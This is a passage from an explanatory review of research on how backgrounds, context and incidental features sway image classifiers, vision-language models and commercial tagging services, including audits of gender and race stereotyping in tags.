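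To compare models, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how often a model scores a genuine picture of the category higher for that label than a picture with only the incidental feature. A perfect result is 1. The network they had used for the search averaged 0.63, and three stronger networks trained on the same ImageNet categories averaged 0.80 to 0.88. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary bird feeder causes a mistake, because the researchers kept only photographs that at least two of four networks had mislabelled.

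The list is also incomplete. An earlier search with looser criteria flagged 630 features in 357 categories but missed the hummingbird feeder. More recent methods reduce the human work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the relations between concepts inside a network to find spurious correlations without human annotation, and gives freight cars and hummingbirds as examples. *DASH* (2025) automatically searches a huge collection of web images for kinds of pictures in which vision-language models report objects that aren't there. It cannot find every such error, partly because some kinds of pictures are too rare in the collection.

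### Searching with captions

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for unexpected associations in vision-language models that rank pictures by how well they match a phrase. Their method needs no labels. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptive words from the captions. The model under test then ranks the pictures for a query such as "person". For each term *e*, the method compares its frequency in the top-ranked pictures with its frequency in the whole collection:

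$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The researchers report a term if the 95% confidence interval for this difference excludes zero and, in most cases, the difference is at least five percentage points.

Captions contain mistakes, but these don't necessarily reverse the result. Suppose the captioner mentions smiling in 80% of pictures with a smile and 10% of those without one. If smiles are 20 points more common among the top pictures, the expected difference in the captions is (0.8 − 0.1) × 20, or 14 points. This calculation assumes that the captioner is equally accurate for the top pictures and the rest. If half the faces in both sets were smiling, but the captioner mentioned 80% of the smiles in the top set and 60% in the whole collection, the method would report a false difference of 10 points.

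On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, a model called AIMv2 ranked smiling faces higher for the query "good". Its top results for "person" over-represented the terms "Asian woman", "Asian man" and "smiling" by 19, 17 and 12 points. The researchers checked 15 such findings, from several models, on a second collection of faces. Fourteen went in the same direction, but some were much smaller. For example, one model's preference for shirts fell from 6 points to 0.4.

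They also tested the method on a planted feature by turning a random half of a set of television pictures grey and using a CLIP model to search for "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million times, and the method identified "black-and-white" as the most biased feature. Because they chose the grey pictures at random, this is good evidence that the lack of colour itself affected the ranking. The face results are weaker evidence about cause, since smiling faces may differ from the others in lighting or pose.

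In a further test, the 16 terms with the largest differences predicted quite well which pictures a CLIP model would rank in its top 5%. The average score was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terms are therefore good candidates for what the model relies on, though a term can predict a ranking without causing it.

Parent and colleagues say that their results depend on the quality of the captions and that a person still has to judge whether an association is harmful. The method can also find only features that the captions mention, which might include a smile or a bird feeder but probably not the padding at the edge of an aeroplane picture.

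## How much do object classifiers depend on backgrounds, and does scale help?

The networks that labelled an empty bird feeder "hummingbird" show that a background alone can produce a label, but not how much of a classifier's ordinary accuracy depends on backgrounds. Researchers have estimated this dependence by testing classifiers on images from unfamiliar places and by pasting objects onto new backgrounds.

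### Moving to a new place

The commercial tagging service that missed the cow on the beach in 2018 was ClarifAI. Its top five tags for another beach picture included "mammal" but not "cow". Beery and colleagues used these pictures to introduce a much larger test with camera traps, which take a picture when they detect movement or heat. Each trap is fixed in place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses what to include.

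The test used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten of the traps, then tested it on pictures the same traps had taken on other days and on pictures from nine traps not used in training. All the traps were in one region, so the species and vegetation were much the same.

| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
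|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the background and halved the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations, from 22 percentage points to 11. But the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Some background remains inside the crop, and a new location can also mean a different camera type, angle and lighting. The test therefore measures the combined effect of everything that changes with location, and the background accounts for an unknown part of it.

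These results come from one 2018 network, but researchers still use the pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, tests a wildlife model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

### The background gap

Pasting an object into a different picture comes closer to changing only its background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet's detailed categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, to make a collection called ImageNet-9, with 450 test pictures per category. They used software to cut out each object and paste it onto backgrounds from other pictures.

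Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could cause errors by themselves. The researchers therefore made two pasted versions of each picture. In one, the new background came from another picture in the same category, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In the other, it came from a random category. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between them:

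$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{same category}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random category}}$$

ResNet-50, a widely used network, was trained on ImageNet and scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% with same-category backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The background gap is the 6-point difference between the last two scores. The full drop of about 20 points overstates the effect of backgrounds, because accuracy fell by 14 points even when the new background suited the object.

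The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for the five ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 for five networks trained only on the nine broad categories. Backgrounds also carry a lot of information. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on pictures with the objects removed identified the missing object's category 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

For 87.5% of the objects in the study, the researchers could find a background that made a network answer with the background's category. This figure reflects a deliberate search for the worst background, which is a much harsher test than an ordinary change of scene. The researchers also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. That estimate includes mistakes caused by pasting the object onto a new background, because it counts any picture the network got right in the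 original and wrong with a random background.

### From a suitable background to an unsuitable one

ImageNet-9 compares suitable backgrounds with random ones. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured what happens in between. They built their collection, ImageNet-OOC1k, in four steps:

1. They removed the main object from each of 1,137 ImageNet photographs and filled the hole with an image-completion program. A person checked every result.
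2. They assembled a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet categories.
3. They calculated how far apart every two categories are.
4. They pasted objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, at random positions and over the full range of distances, which gave 953,862 pictures.

The distance comes from classifiers themselves. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each category. To score a category, it multiplies the features it has extracted from the picture by those weights and adds up the results. Two categories are close if their weights point in similar directions:

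$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

where *w* is a category's list of weights. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. By this measure a hen's nearest neighbours are other birds. If a photograph originally showed a hen, its background therefore counts as a close match for another bird and a poor match for objects whose categories lie far from "hen".

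All 35 models tested, including older networks, newer designs and a version of CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest categories than for the 25 nearest, with an average drop of 14.5 points.

The researchers also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower for objects on plain black, plain white or random noise than for the original photographs. When shown backgrounds without their objects, six representative models named the missing object's exact category 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These models get most of their accuracy from the object, but the background contributes substantially.

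About a quarter of the wrong answers for empty backgrounds were among the 25 categories nearest to the missing object's category, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. Others described what was left in the picture, such as "seashore" for a coast. Both kinds of answer are reasonable when the object has been removed, so low accuracy on empty backgrounds isn't a defect.

### Is the decline real?

Some of the decline could come from the way the researchers made the pictures. They checked 18 properties of the pasted objects, such as size, position and the shape of the outline, and found that none varied much with distance (the largest correlation was 0.027). When they adjusted for placement, size, and the general difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the average decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9 but persisted in every model. Also adjusting for how sharply the object's edge stood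 out made almost no difference.

These adjustments therefore remove about a third of the original decline, mostly because some cut-outs are harder to recognise than others on any background. The adjustments can't rule out a mismatch between a particular object and a particular scene. For example, a bird photographed in daylight may look more natural in another outdoor scene than in a dim room, whatever a classifier has learned about birds and rooms.

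The result could also be circular, because eight of the 35 models helped to define the distances. But accuracy also fell by an average of 13.3 points in model families that played no part in defining them, compared with 15.4 points among the eight. Recalculating the distances with three separately trained networks gave a decline of 12.0 points.

The decline depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues instead used WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, accuracy fell at first and then recovered. It also recovered when they compared categories by the visual similarity of their example pictures, and ended about 2 points above where it started. They haven't tested whether their main measure matches people's judgements, so the results don't show that classifiers do worse as combinations look stranger to people.

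One plausible reason for the difference is how the last layer computes scores. If two categories have similar weights, the features that raise one category's score also raise the other's. A background typical of hens would then raise the score for any bird pasted onto it, but would raise the score less, or even lower it, for a category with dissimilar weights. A decline along this measure would therefore be unsurprising, though it would still be a real effect of the background on the classifier's answer.

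### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

Backgrounds also differ widely, which the average does not show. For each of the 260 backgrounds, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between distance and the average accuracy of five models.

| Correlation between distance and accuracy | Backgrounds |
|---|---|
| −0.5 or below | 129 |
| Between −0.5 and 0 | 55 |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | 51 |
| Above 0.5 | 25 |

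On 76 of the backgrounds (29%), accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. These reversals were more common in human-made settings, while natural scenes mostly showed the expected decline. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that natural scenes create stronger expectations than human-made settings, where almost anything might plausibly turn up. That would explain a weak effect in human-made settings better than a reversed one.

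### When the object is found and then lost

A model may detect an object and still give the wrong answer. The researchers examined this in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches (196 in this case) and combines information from them into a single summary. They applied the model's final scoring step to each patch separately to see which category scored highest.

In some errors, called "found-but-lost", many patches favoured the correct category but the summary did not. The correct category was among the model's top five in 98.7% of these errors, and typically came second. In errors where few patches favoured the correct category, it was in the top five only 37% of the time.

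The model's patches and summary both moved towards the correct category until the last stage of processing, when the patches kept moving towards it but the summary moved away. This suggests the model had useful evidence about the object but combined it badly, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

To see how many of these errors were recoverable, the researchers wrote a rule that sometimes replaced the model's first choice with its second. The rule depended on how close the two scores were, how far apart the two categories were, and whether the patches supporting the second choice formed a more compact cluster. On 75,000 pictures, it corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and changed 456 correct answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the researchers had chosen the rule's settings on the same pictures, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

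Most of the decline with distance came from pictures in which few patches favoured the object. The number of found-but-lost errors changed only modestly as the background became less suitable.

### Do stronger networks rely less on backgrounds?

Early evidence on scale was mixed. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on ImageNet pictures with either the object painted white or the background replaced. A small network, ResNet-18, still identified the hidden object in 0.9% of the pictures, compared with 5.9% for the strongest network in their comparison, which had trained on about a billion images. But stronger networks also lost less accuracy when the background was replaced.

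Xiao and colleagues likewise found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on backgrounds alone and also had smaller background gaps. These findings are compatible because a stronger network can extract more information from every part of the picture. If its evidence from the object improves faster than its evidence from the background, the network will more often classify by the object when the two conflict.

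It is less clear what makes the gap shrink. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same type of network on up to 16 times as many images, overall accuracy improved but the gap barely changed. Training on 144 detailed categories instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. The researchers could not explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than those trained on part of it.

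Larger models are also less affected by a shortcut that got into ImageNet by accident. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it often changed its answer to "carton". The accuracy of a much larger model that had first trained on 3.6 billion images fell by only 3.1 points. Every model they tested was affected. The largest models also differed from ResNet-50 in design and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from size.

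### CelebA and UrbanCars

In the largest study of scale, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models that match pictures to phrases. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. The study measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two other standard tests.

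The first is CelebA, the celebrity photographs on which Sagawa and colleagues' network did badly at recognising blond men. Gender is the incidental feature. The models classified hair colour zero-shot, using phrases such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and "a photo of a person with brown hair".

The second, UrbanCars, comes from Li and colleagues. Each picture has a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a scene behind them, all pasted together from different photographs. The task is to classify the car's body type as "urban", which includes sedans and hatchbacks, or "country", which includes pickup trucks and vans. The scene might be an alley or a forest road, and the smaller object a traffic light or a cow. There are two types each of car, scene and object, so the collection has eight groups.

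Li and colleagues designed UrbanCars for training as well as testing. In the training pictures, the scene and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in only 0.25% of the pictures. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that a standard network trained on this set scored 97.6% on pictures with the usual mix of groups but did far worse on unusual ones.

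| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual mix of groups | 97.6% |
| Only the scene conflicts with the car | 82.3% |
| Only the object conflicts with the car | 86.4% |
| Both conflict with the car | 28.4% |

The collapse in the last row fits the weights calculated earlier for cows and camels. The best weight for a cue that is right 95% of the time is 2.94. If the scene and the object favor different answers, their weights cancel and the answer depends on the car. If both favor the wrong answer, their weights add up to 5.89, and a third cue would have to be right more than 99.7% of the time to outweigh them.

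### Model size, data size and curation

Sarridis and colleagues calculated rank correlations between each design choice and the models' results. For model size, a value of 1 would mean that the ranking by size matched the ranking by accuracy, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
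| Size of training collection | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better at ImageNet and somewhat better at recognising hair colour in every group, but model size barely predicted performance on UrbanCars. The size of the training dataset was a useful predictor on all three tests.

A high ImageNet score also does not guarantee a good result on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

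Part of the explanation may be that larger models make better use of context. On UrbanCars images, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the accompanying object both matched the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between training set size and accuracy was about the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

Correlations across 194 models can be misleading because larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared every pair of models within 11 sets whose members differed only in size. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

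The losses behind that average are concentrated in SigLIP, a family of models from Google. Between the smallest and largest model in each set, UrbanCars accuracy fell in all five SigLIP sets. Among the six sets from other families, it rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell sharply in one. Accuracy also changed erratically within sets. In one SigLIP set, it fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. The safest conclusion is that making a model larger has no dependable effect on this test.

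The evidence on curation, the selection of better image-text pairs for training, is encouraging but mixed. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole 25-point difference to curation, but the averages cover different models, so some of it could come from the models' designs. They also found that models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection, and those trained on CommonPool-1B, its unfiltered counterpart, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the models trained on the filtered collection did far better, at 81.1% to 52.7%. In a further comparison of models with the same design, those trained on curated and larger collections tended to do better.

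### How far do these tests generalise?

UrbanCars is an odd task for a model that was never trained on it, because the 95% correlations in the UrbanCars training set don't affect that model. The model can only use associations it has already learned from the web, so the test measures whether a cow and a field in the image make it more likely to match a sedan with a phrase like "a photo of a pickup car".

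Some of the errors may have nothing to do with context. The three "country" phrases mention trucks, jeeps and pickups, but the "country" label also covers vans and minivans. The supplement's car list puts the Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupé among the urban cars and the convertible among the country ones. The test set also has only 500 pictures spread over eight groups, so a few pictures can noticeably change the lowest score.

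Noise of this kind weakens correlations, but it can't fully explain the 0.05, since the size of the training collection still correlated with the same scores at 0.41. The wording of the phrases also matters. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 sentence templates instead of one, the correlation between parameters and UrbanCars accuracy rose to 0.19, still much weaker than the 0.68 for ImageNet.

CelebA uses real photographs, but it tests only the pairing of hair colour with gender. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) argue that CelebA and Waterbirds are too simple because each links a single incidental feature to a single label. They built a harder test from computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. In some versions, two breeds share two settings during training, then swap settings with the other two breeds in the test. Larger networks sometimes did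 better, but the gains depended on the training method.

Together, the tests give good reason to doubt that adding parameters alone will stop a model from relying on context. They can't establish how much a given increase in size changes that reliance in general. The 194 models also include no proprietary systems and nothing above 3.6 billion parameters.

### Models that answer questions

Asking a vision-language model questions about a picture tests more directly whether the setting changes what it reports. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked models whether particular objects were present in everyday photographs. Half the questions were about objects that were present but unexpected, and half were about absent objects that would have suited the scene. In their examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a nonexistent ball on a baseball field.

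GPT-5's F1 score fell from 100 on 50 ordinary questions to about 61 on questions about different objects in the same pictures. F1 combines how many objects a model misses with how many it wrongly reports as present, and a perfect score is 100. Three smaller models' scores fell by similar amounts.

The researchers conclude that the context caused the drop, since the pictures were identical. But the objects differed, and some may have been harder to see. One question was whether a scene with a cow contained a sheep, which tests whether a model can tell the two animals apart as much as whether it relies on the scene.

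The main test had 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures. GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, scored 79.6. GPT-5 answered "yes" to 42% of the questions, although the correct answer was "yes" for half of them, so it missed objects somewhat more often than it reported absent ones. The researchers chose the unexpected objects from the smaller ones in each picture, which again makes it hard to isolate the effect of context.

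Context can affect how models describe an object as well as whether they detect it. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that vision-language models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background, and traces these errors to a tendency to infer colour from the surrounding area.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is no longer a leading model. Neither the ImageNet-OOC1k experiments nor the study of 194 models measured how much any proprietary system released in 2026 depends on backgrounds.

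## How do workplaces and other settings change the tags given to people?

Researchers have also changed the backgrounds behind people, mostly to test commercial tagging services, or taggers. The companies don't release their training pictures and generally don't publish the full list of possible tags, so outsiders have to send in pictures to work out what affects the tags.

In *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) pasted portraits of 597 people into eight settings each and checked whether five taggers assigned the same gender to a person every time.

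### The same people in eight settings

The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for research. Of the people pictured, 307 identified themselves as women and 290 as men. All wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, and are shown against a white background. The researchers cut out each person and pasted them onto one photograph of each of eight settings. They expected people to associate four of the settings with women (a wedding dress shop, a baby nursery, a home kitchen and a kindergarten classroom) and four with men (a mechanic's garage, a professional kitchen, a sports bar and a university classroom).

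To check this, they had US crowdworkers rate the empty settings from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine), with about 50 ratings per picture. Both classrooms were rated 5, or neutral. Only the dress shop, at 0, and the garage, at 9, had strongly gendered ratings.

In December 2019 the researchers sent the 4,776 combined pictures to Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM's Watson and Microsoft's Computer Vision. These are general-purpose services, but their vocabularies include gendered tags such as "woman" and "boy". The researchers counted a person as a woman if feminine tags outnumbered masculine ones, and as a man if masculine tags outnumbered feminine ones. They counted everyone else as neutral, including people who received no gendered tags.

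A setting could change more than the gender tags. Watson returned "stubble", "actor" and "young man" for one man's plain portrait. Those tags disappeared when the dress shop was behind him, and the new ones included a women's cape and a women's scarf, although he was still wearing the grey T-shirt.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For women it is

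$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{women tagged as women}}{\text{people tagged as women} + \text{actual number of women}}$$

For the eight settings, the researchers included only pictures for which the tagger had returned at least one tag related to the setting.

| Setting | Crowd rating | People Clarifai tagged as women | Clarifai F1, women | Amazon F1, women | Amazon F1, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
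| No background | – | 128 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 217 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 191 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 250 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
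| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.82 |

Clarifai tagged 370 people as women against the dress shop background and 17 against the garage background, although the same 307 women appeared in both. The people, their poses and their clothes were identical, so the background must have caused the difference.

### Was it the stereotype?

That doesn't show that the gender stereotype was responsible, because the study used only one photograph of each setting. The garage picture might differ from the dress shop picture in brightness or colour as well as in its associations. Barlas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether a pink or blue nursery would make a difference.

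Clarifai mostly tagged fewer people as women in settings that the crowd rated as more masculine. The sports bar was a large exception. It has a masculine rating of 7, yet Clarifai tagged more people as women there than in any setting except the dress shop. The rank correlation between the masculine rating and the number of people tagged as women is −0.69 across all eight settings. It is −0.98 without the sports bar, but that is not a fair test because it leaves out the one setting that doesn't fit the pattern.

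The F1 scores for women are also identical in the dress shop and the sports bar, which looks bad for the stereotype explanation. But the same score can come from different mistakes. The published counts and F1 scores make it possible to work out, to within a few people, whom Clarifai tagged as what:

| Setting | Women tagged as women | Women tagged as men | Men tagged as men | Men tagged as women |
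|---|---|---|---|---|
| No background | 128 | 69 | 290 | 0 |
| Wedding dress shop | 298 | 0 | 115 | 72 |
| Sports bar | 245 | 35 | 272 | 5 |
| Mechanic's garage | 17 | 116 | 288 | 0 |

In the dress shop, Clarifai tagged about a quarter of the men as women and none of the women as men. In the garage, it tagged more than a third of the women as men and none of the men as women. These errors fit gender stereotypes. In the sports bar, Clarifai was more accurate for women, with few errors in either direction, and the ratings don't explain why.

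Short tag lists could also explain some of the changes. A tagger returns only so many tags, so if several describe the garage, fewer are left for the person. This could remove gender tags without any stereotype being involved. But the limit alone can't explain all of Clarifai's results, because the pattern reversed between settings. In the garage, nearly everyone who ended up neutral was a woman (about 174 women and 2 men), while in the dress shop it was mostly men (about 103 men and 9 women).

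It may matter more for the other taggers. Watson returned no clear gender for anyone in five of the eight settings. Amazon left most people neutral in seven settings, and Imagga in four. Amazon's F1 score of 0 for women in the garage is easy to misread, because Amazon tagged only about four of them as men and left the other 303 neutral. Clarifai scored slightly higher there, at 0.10, but gave 116 women the wrong gender. For many uses, no gender tag would be better than a wrong one.

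Amazon's results don't fit the stereotype well either. In the garage, it tagged 208 people as men and none as women, which does fit. But in the dress shop it tagged 46 people as men and 9 as women, and its highest score for men was in the university classroom, which the crowd had rated neutral.

Microsoft's tagger, by contrast, tagged 99 people as women in the home kitchen, 84 in the professional kitchen and 2 in the garage. Nearly all of the 99 were women, so the home kitchen seems to have helped it recognize women without leading it to tag men as women.

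### The problem with the plain portraits

Comparisons between a setting and no background are less reliable than comparisons between two settings. For all five taggers, the counts for the plain portraits are identical to those in an earlier audit, *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019). The tags for that audit date from October 2018, 14 months before the researchers collected tags for the eight settings. Any update to a service in those months would look like an effect of the background.

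Updates to a tagger can change its results a lot. Barlas, Krahn and colleagues, in *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, sent the plain portraits to the taggers again in August 2021. Amazon's F1 score had dropped from 0.84 to 0.60 for women and risen from 0.37 to 0.86 for men. These scores are almost the same as its December 2019 scores for portraits against the university classroom background.

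It isn't clear when Amazon made the change. If it was before December 2019, the garage may not have improved Amazon's score for men, since 0.82 would be slightly below the updated service's score on plain portraits. Clarifai's score for women had also risen by 2021, from 0.59 to 0.73. Compared with 0.73, the kindergarten and university classrooms gave no improvement, and the home kitchen gave very little. The gap between the dress shop and the garage remains, because the researchers collected both sets of tags in the same month.

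### Accuracy against fairness

Barlas and colleagues found that Clarifai was the best of the five taggers at recognising gender when a setting was present, and that its output was also the most like human stereotyping. They argue that a company can either let its tagger use stereotypes and get more genders right, or avoid stereotypes and accept more mistakes. They compare this trade-off with airport body scanners, where an officer looks at each passenger and chooses one of two modes. This is quick and accurate for most passengers but often fails for people whose bodies don't match the officer's expectation.

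Part of the case for human-like stereotyping concerns abstract tags, which describe personality, mood, occupation or looks. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract language for someone who fits their expectations ("doctor") and more concrete language for someone who doesn't ("man in white"). In the dress shop, abstract tags made up 21.6% of Clarifai's tags for women and 18.0% for men. But the increase from the plain portraits did not differ significantly between women and men, and in the garage the shares were about equal. This is weak evidence that the setting made Clarifai's descriptions more stereotyped.

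The experiment also can't show that stereotypes improve accuracy. Every person appears in every setting, so the setting contains no information about anyone's gender. The dress shop raised Clarifai's F1 score for women but lowered its score for men from 0.89 to 0.57. By the counts above, Clarifai correctly identified the gender of about 70% of people with no background, 69% in the dress shop and 51% in the garage. It was most accurate in the sports bar, at 87%, where its errors were less stereotyped than in the other two settings.

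A trade-off is more plausible in ordinary photographs, where the setting often predicts gender. If most people pictured in garages are men, a tagger that relies on the garage may be more accurate overall but mislabel female mechanics more often, just as a classifier that relies on grass may miss cows on sand.

The effects also varied by race. Barlas and colleagues compared the mix of tags for each plain portrait with the mix for the same person in a setting. In six of the eight settings, Clarifai's mix changed more for Black people than for at least one other group. Amazon's changed more for women than for men in all eight, and in most of them it changed more for Asian people than for some other groups. Someone using these services to study photographs would get less consistent descriptions of some groups than of others.

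### Audits that compare different people

Taggers can produce stereotyped tags even when a photo shows no setting. In the 2018 tests of plain portraits, Kyriakou and colleagues found that Imagga tagged 465 people as men and one as a woman. Clarifai applied the tag "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. Both taggers used more tags about physical attractiveness for women than for men. Watson returned at least one occupation, such as "scientist" or "actor", for about a third of the portraits, though nothing in them indicates a job.

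Everyone wears the same clothes against a white background, so clothing and background can't explain these differences. The audit can't narrow the cause down much further, because the people's faces, hair and make-up all vary.

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested image taggers on official portraits of members of the US Congress, who all have the same job. After adjusting for race, age and party, they estimated that Google's service returned about 5.3 labels about the body and physical traits for each woman and 1.8 for each man. It returned about 3 occupation labels for each woman and 4.7 for each man.

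Most of Google's labels were correct, as crowdworkers confirmed on a separate set of 9,250 photographs that the politicians had tweeted. The bias was in which correct labels the service returned. For example, visible hair was only about 1.1 times as common in the women's portraits as in the men's, but the label "hairstyle" appeared for more than half of the women and hardly any men.

Microsoft's service returned "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that contained neither. In the experiment with pasted backgrounds, the setting changed the tags for the person, but here something about the person or the rest of the portrait apparently led the service to report a false setting. Schwemmer and colleagues can't tell what caused this, because they compared different people in different clothes. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that a vision-language model also assigned hair-colour labels more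 often to the women in these portraits.

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested Clarifai and Amazon on 400 pictures, half of them of people with Down syndrome. In both halves, labels about looks went more often to women, and labels about education and skills went more often to men. The researchers used uncropped pictures from several sources for this part of the test, so differences in clothing or background may have contributed.

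### Changing only the face, the skin or the clothes

In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) did the reverse of the background experiment by keeping the setting and changing the face. They collected 64,500 pictures through image searches for 129 jobs and used a neural network to make each face look more masculine or more feminine, in seven steps. They pasted back only the facial skin, so the hair, clothes and workplace stayed the same.

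They then counted how often four taggers (Google, Amazon, Watson and Clarifai) returned each label at each step. Many occupation labels became more or less common as the faces changed, broadly in line with the real gender gap in jobs such as nursing and science. Similar edits to apparent race had less effect. This is good evidence that the face influences the occupation label even when the workplace stays the same, provided the network changed nothing else relevant. Its edits may have included make-up, because it had learned what "feminine" looks like mainly from photographs of celebrities.

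The best-known case from 2020 concerns skin colour. In *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, Kayser-Bril (2020) reported that Google's tagger returned "gun" for a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The photographs were different, so the angle, the lighting or the thermometer itself could explain the result.

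Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, describes a second, better test, which used a single picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. Google's service labelled the picture "gun", but labelled it "tool" when the hand was given a light overlay. Skin colour is the obvious explanation, though an overlay also alters the contrast between the hand and the object. One picture can't show how often this happens.

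Google apologised but said it had found thermometers and other objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, with no evidence of systematic bias. It then raised the confidence threshold for the label "gun". A higher threshold would reduce false alarms for everyone but wouldn't remove any link between skin colour and guns that the service had learned. In later tests on cartoons, Kayser-Bril found that darkening a character's skin was usually enough to make Google's service label the character as an animal.

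The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) has the clearest test of clothing. Its journalists ran hundreds of photographs through services that score how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. Microsoft's service scored a picture of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men in underwear at 14%. The people, poses and garments all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of gender.

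One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then photographed himself. Microsoft's service scored him below 22% in long trousers with a bare chest, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was beside him. The man was the same each time, so the bra almost certainly raised the score, whether or not he was wearing it. The test covers one person and one garment, and the pose may have shifted a little between photographs. It suggests that some of the gap in scores between women and men in underwear could come from the clothes, but it can't show how much.

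The newspaper also tested such pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A post with the two women got 8 views in an hour, and one with the two men got 655. The journalists suspected that LinkedIn was using a similar score to restrict posts, but they had no access to its system, and other factors affect how many people see a post. Microsoft said its initial results did not suggest that the tool wrongly flagged women disproportionately often.

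### Changes to the services since 2019

Several of these taggers have changed or closed. Google removed gender labels from its service in February 2020, so Barlas and colleagues had to drop the service from their experiment. IBM stopped accepting new users for Watson's image tagger in January 2021 and scheduled it to close at the end of that year.

The August 2021 retest found little change in how Microsoft's service tagged gender, and Imagga still tagged almost no one as a woman. Amazon's service now used 46 different tags for the portraits, up from 32, and the new tags included a masculine one, "boy". Clarifai had dropped "strength" and "confidence" but still returned at least one personality tag for 99% of the portraits.

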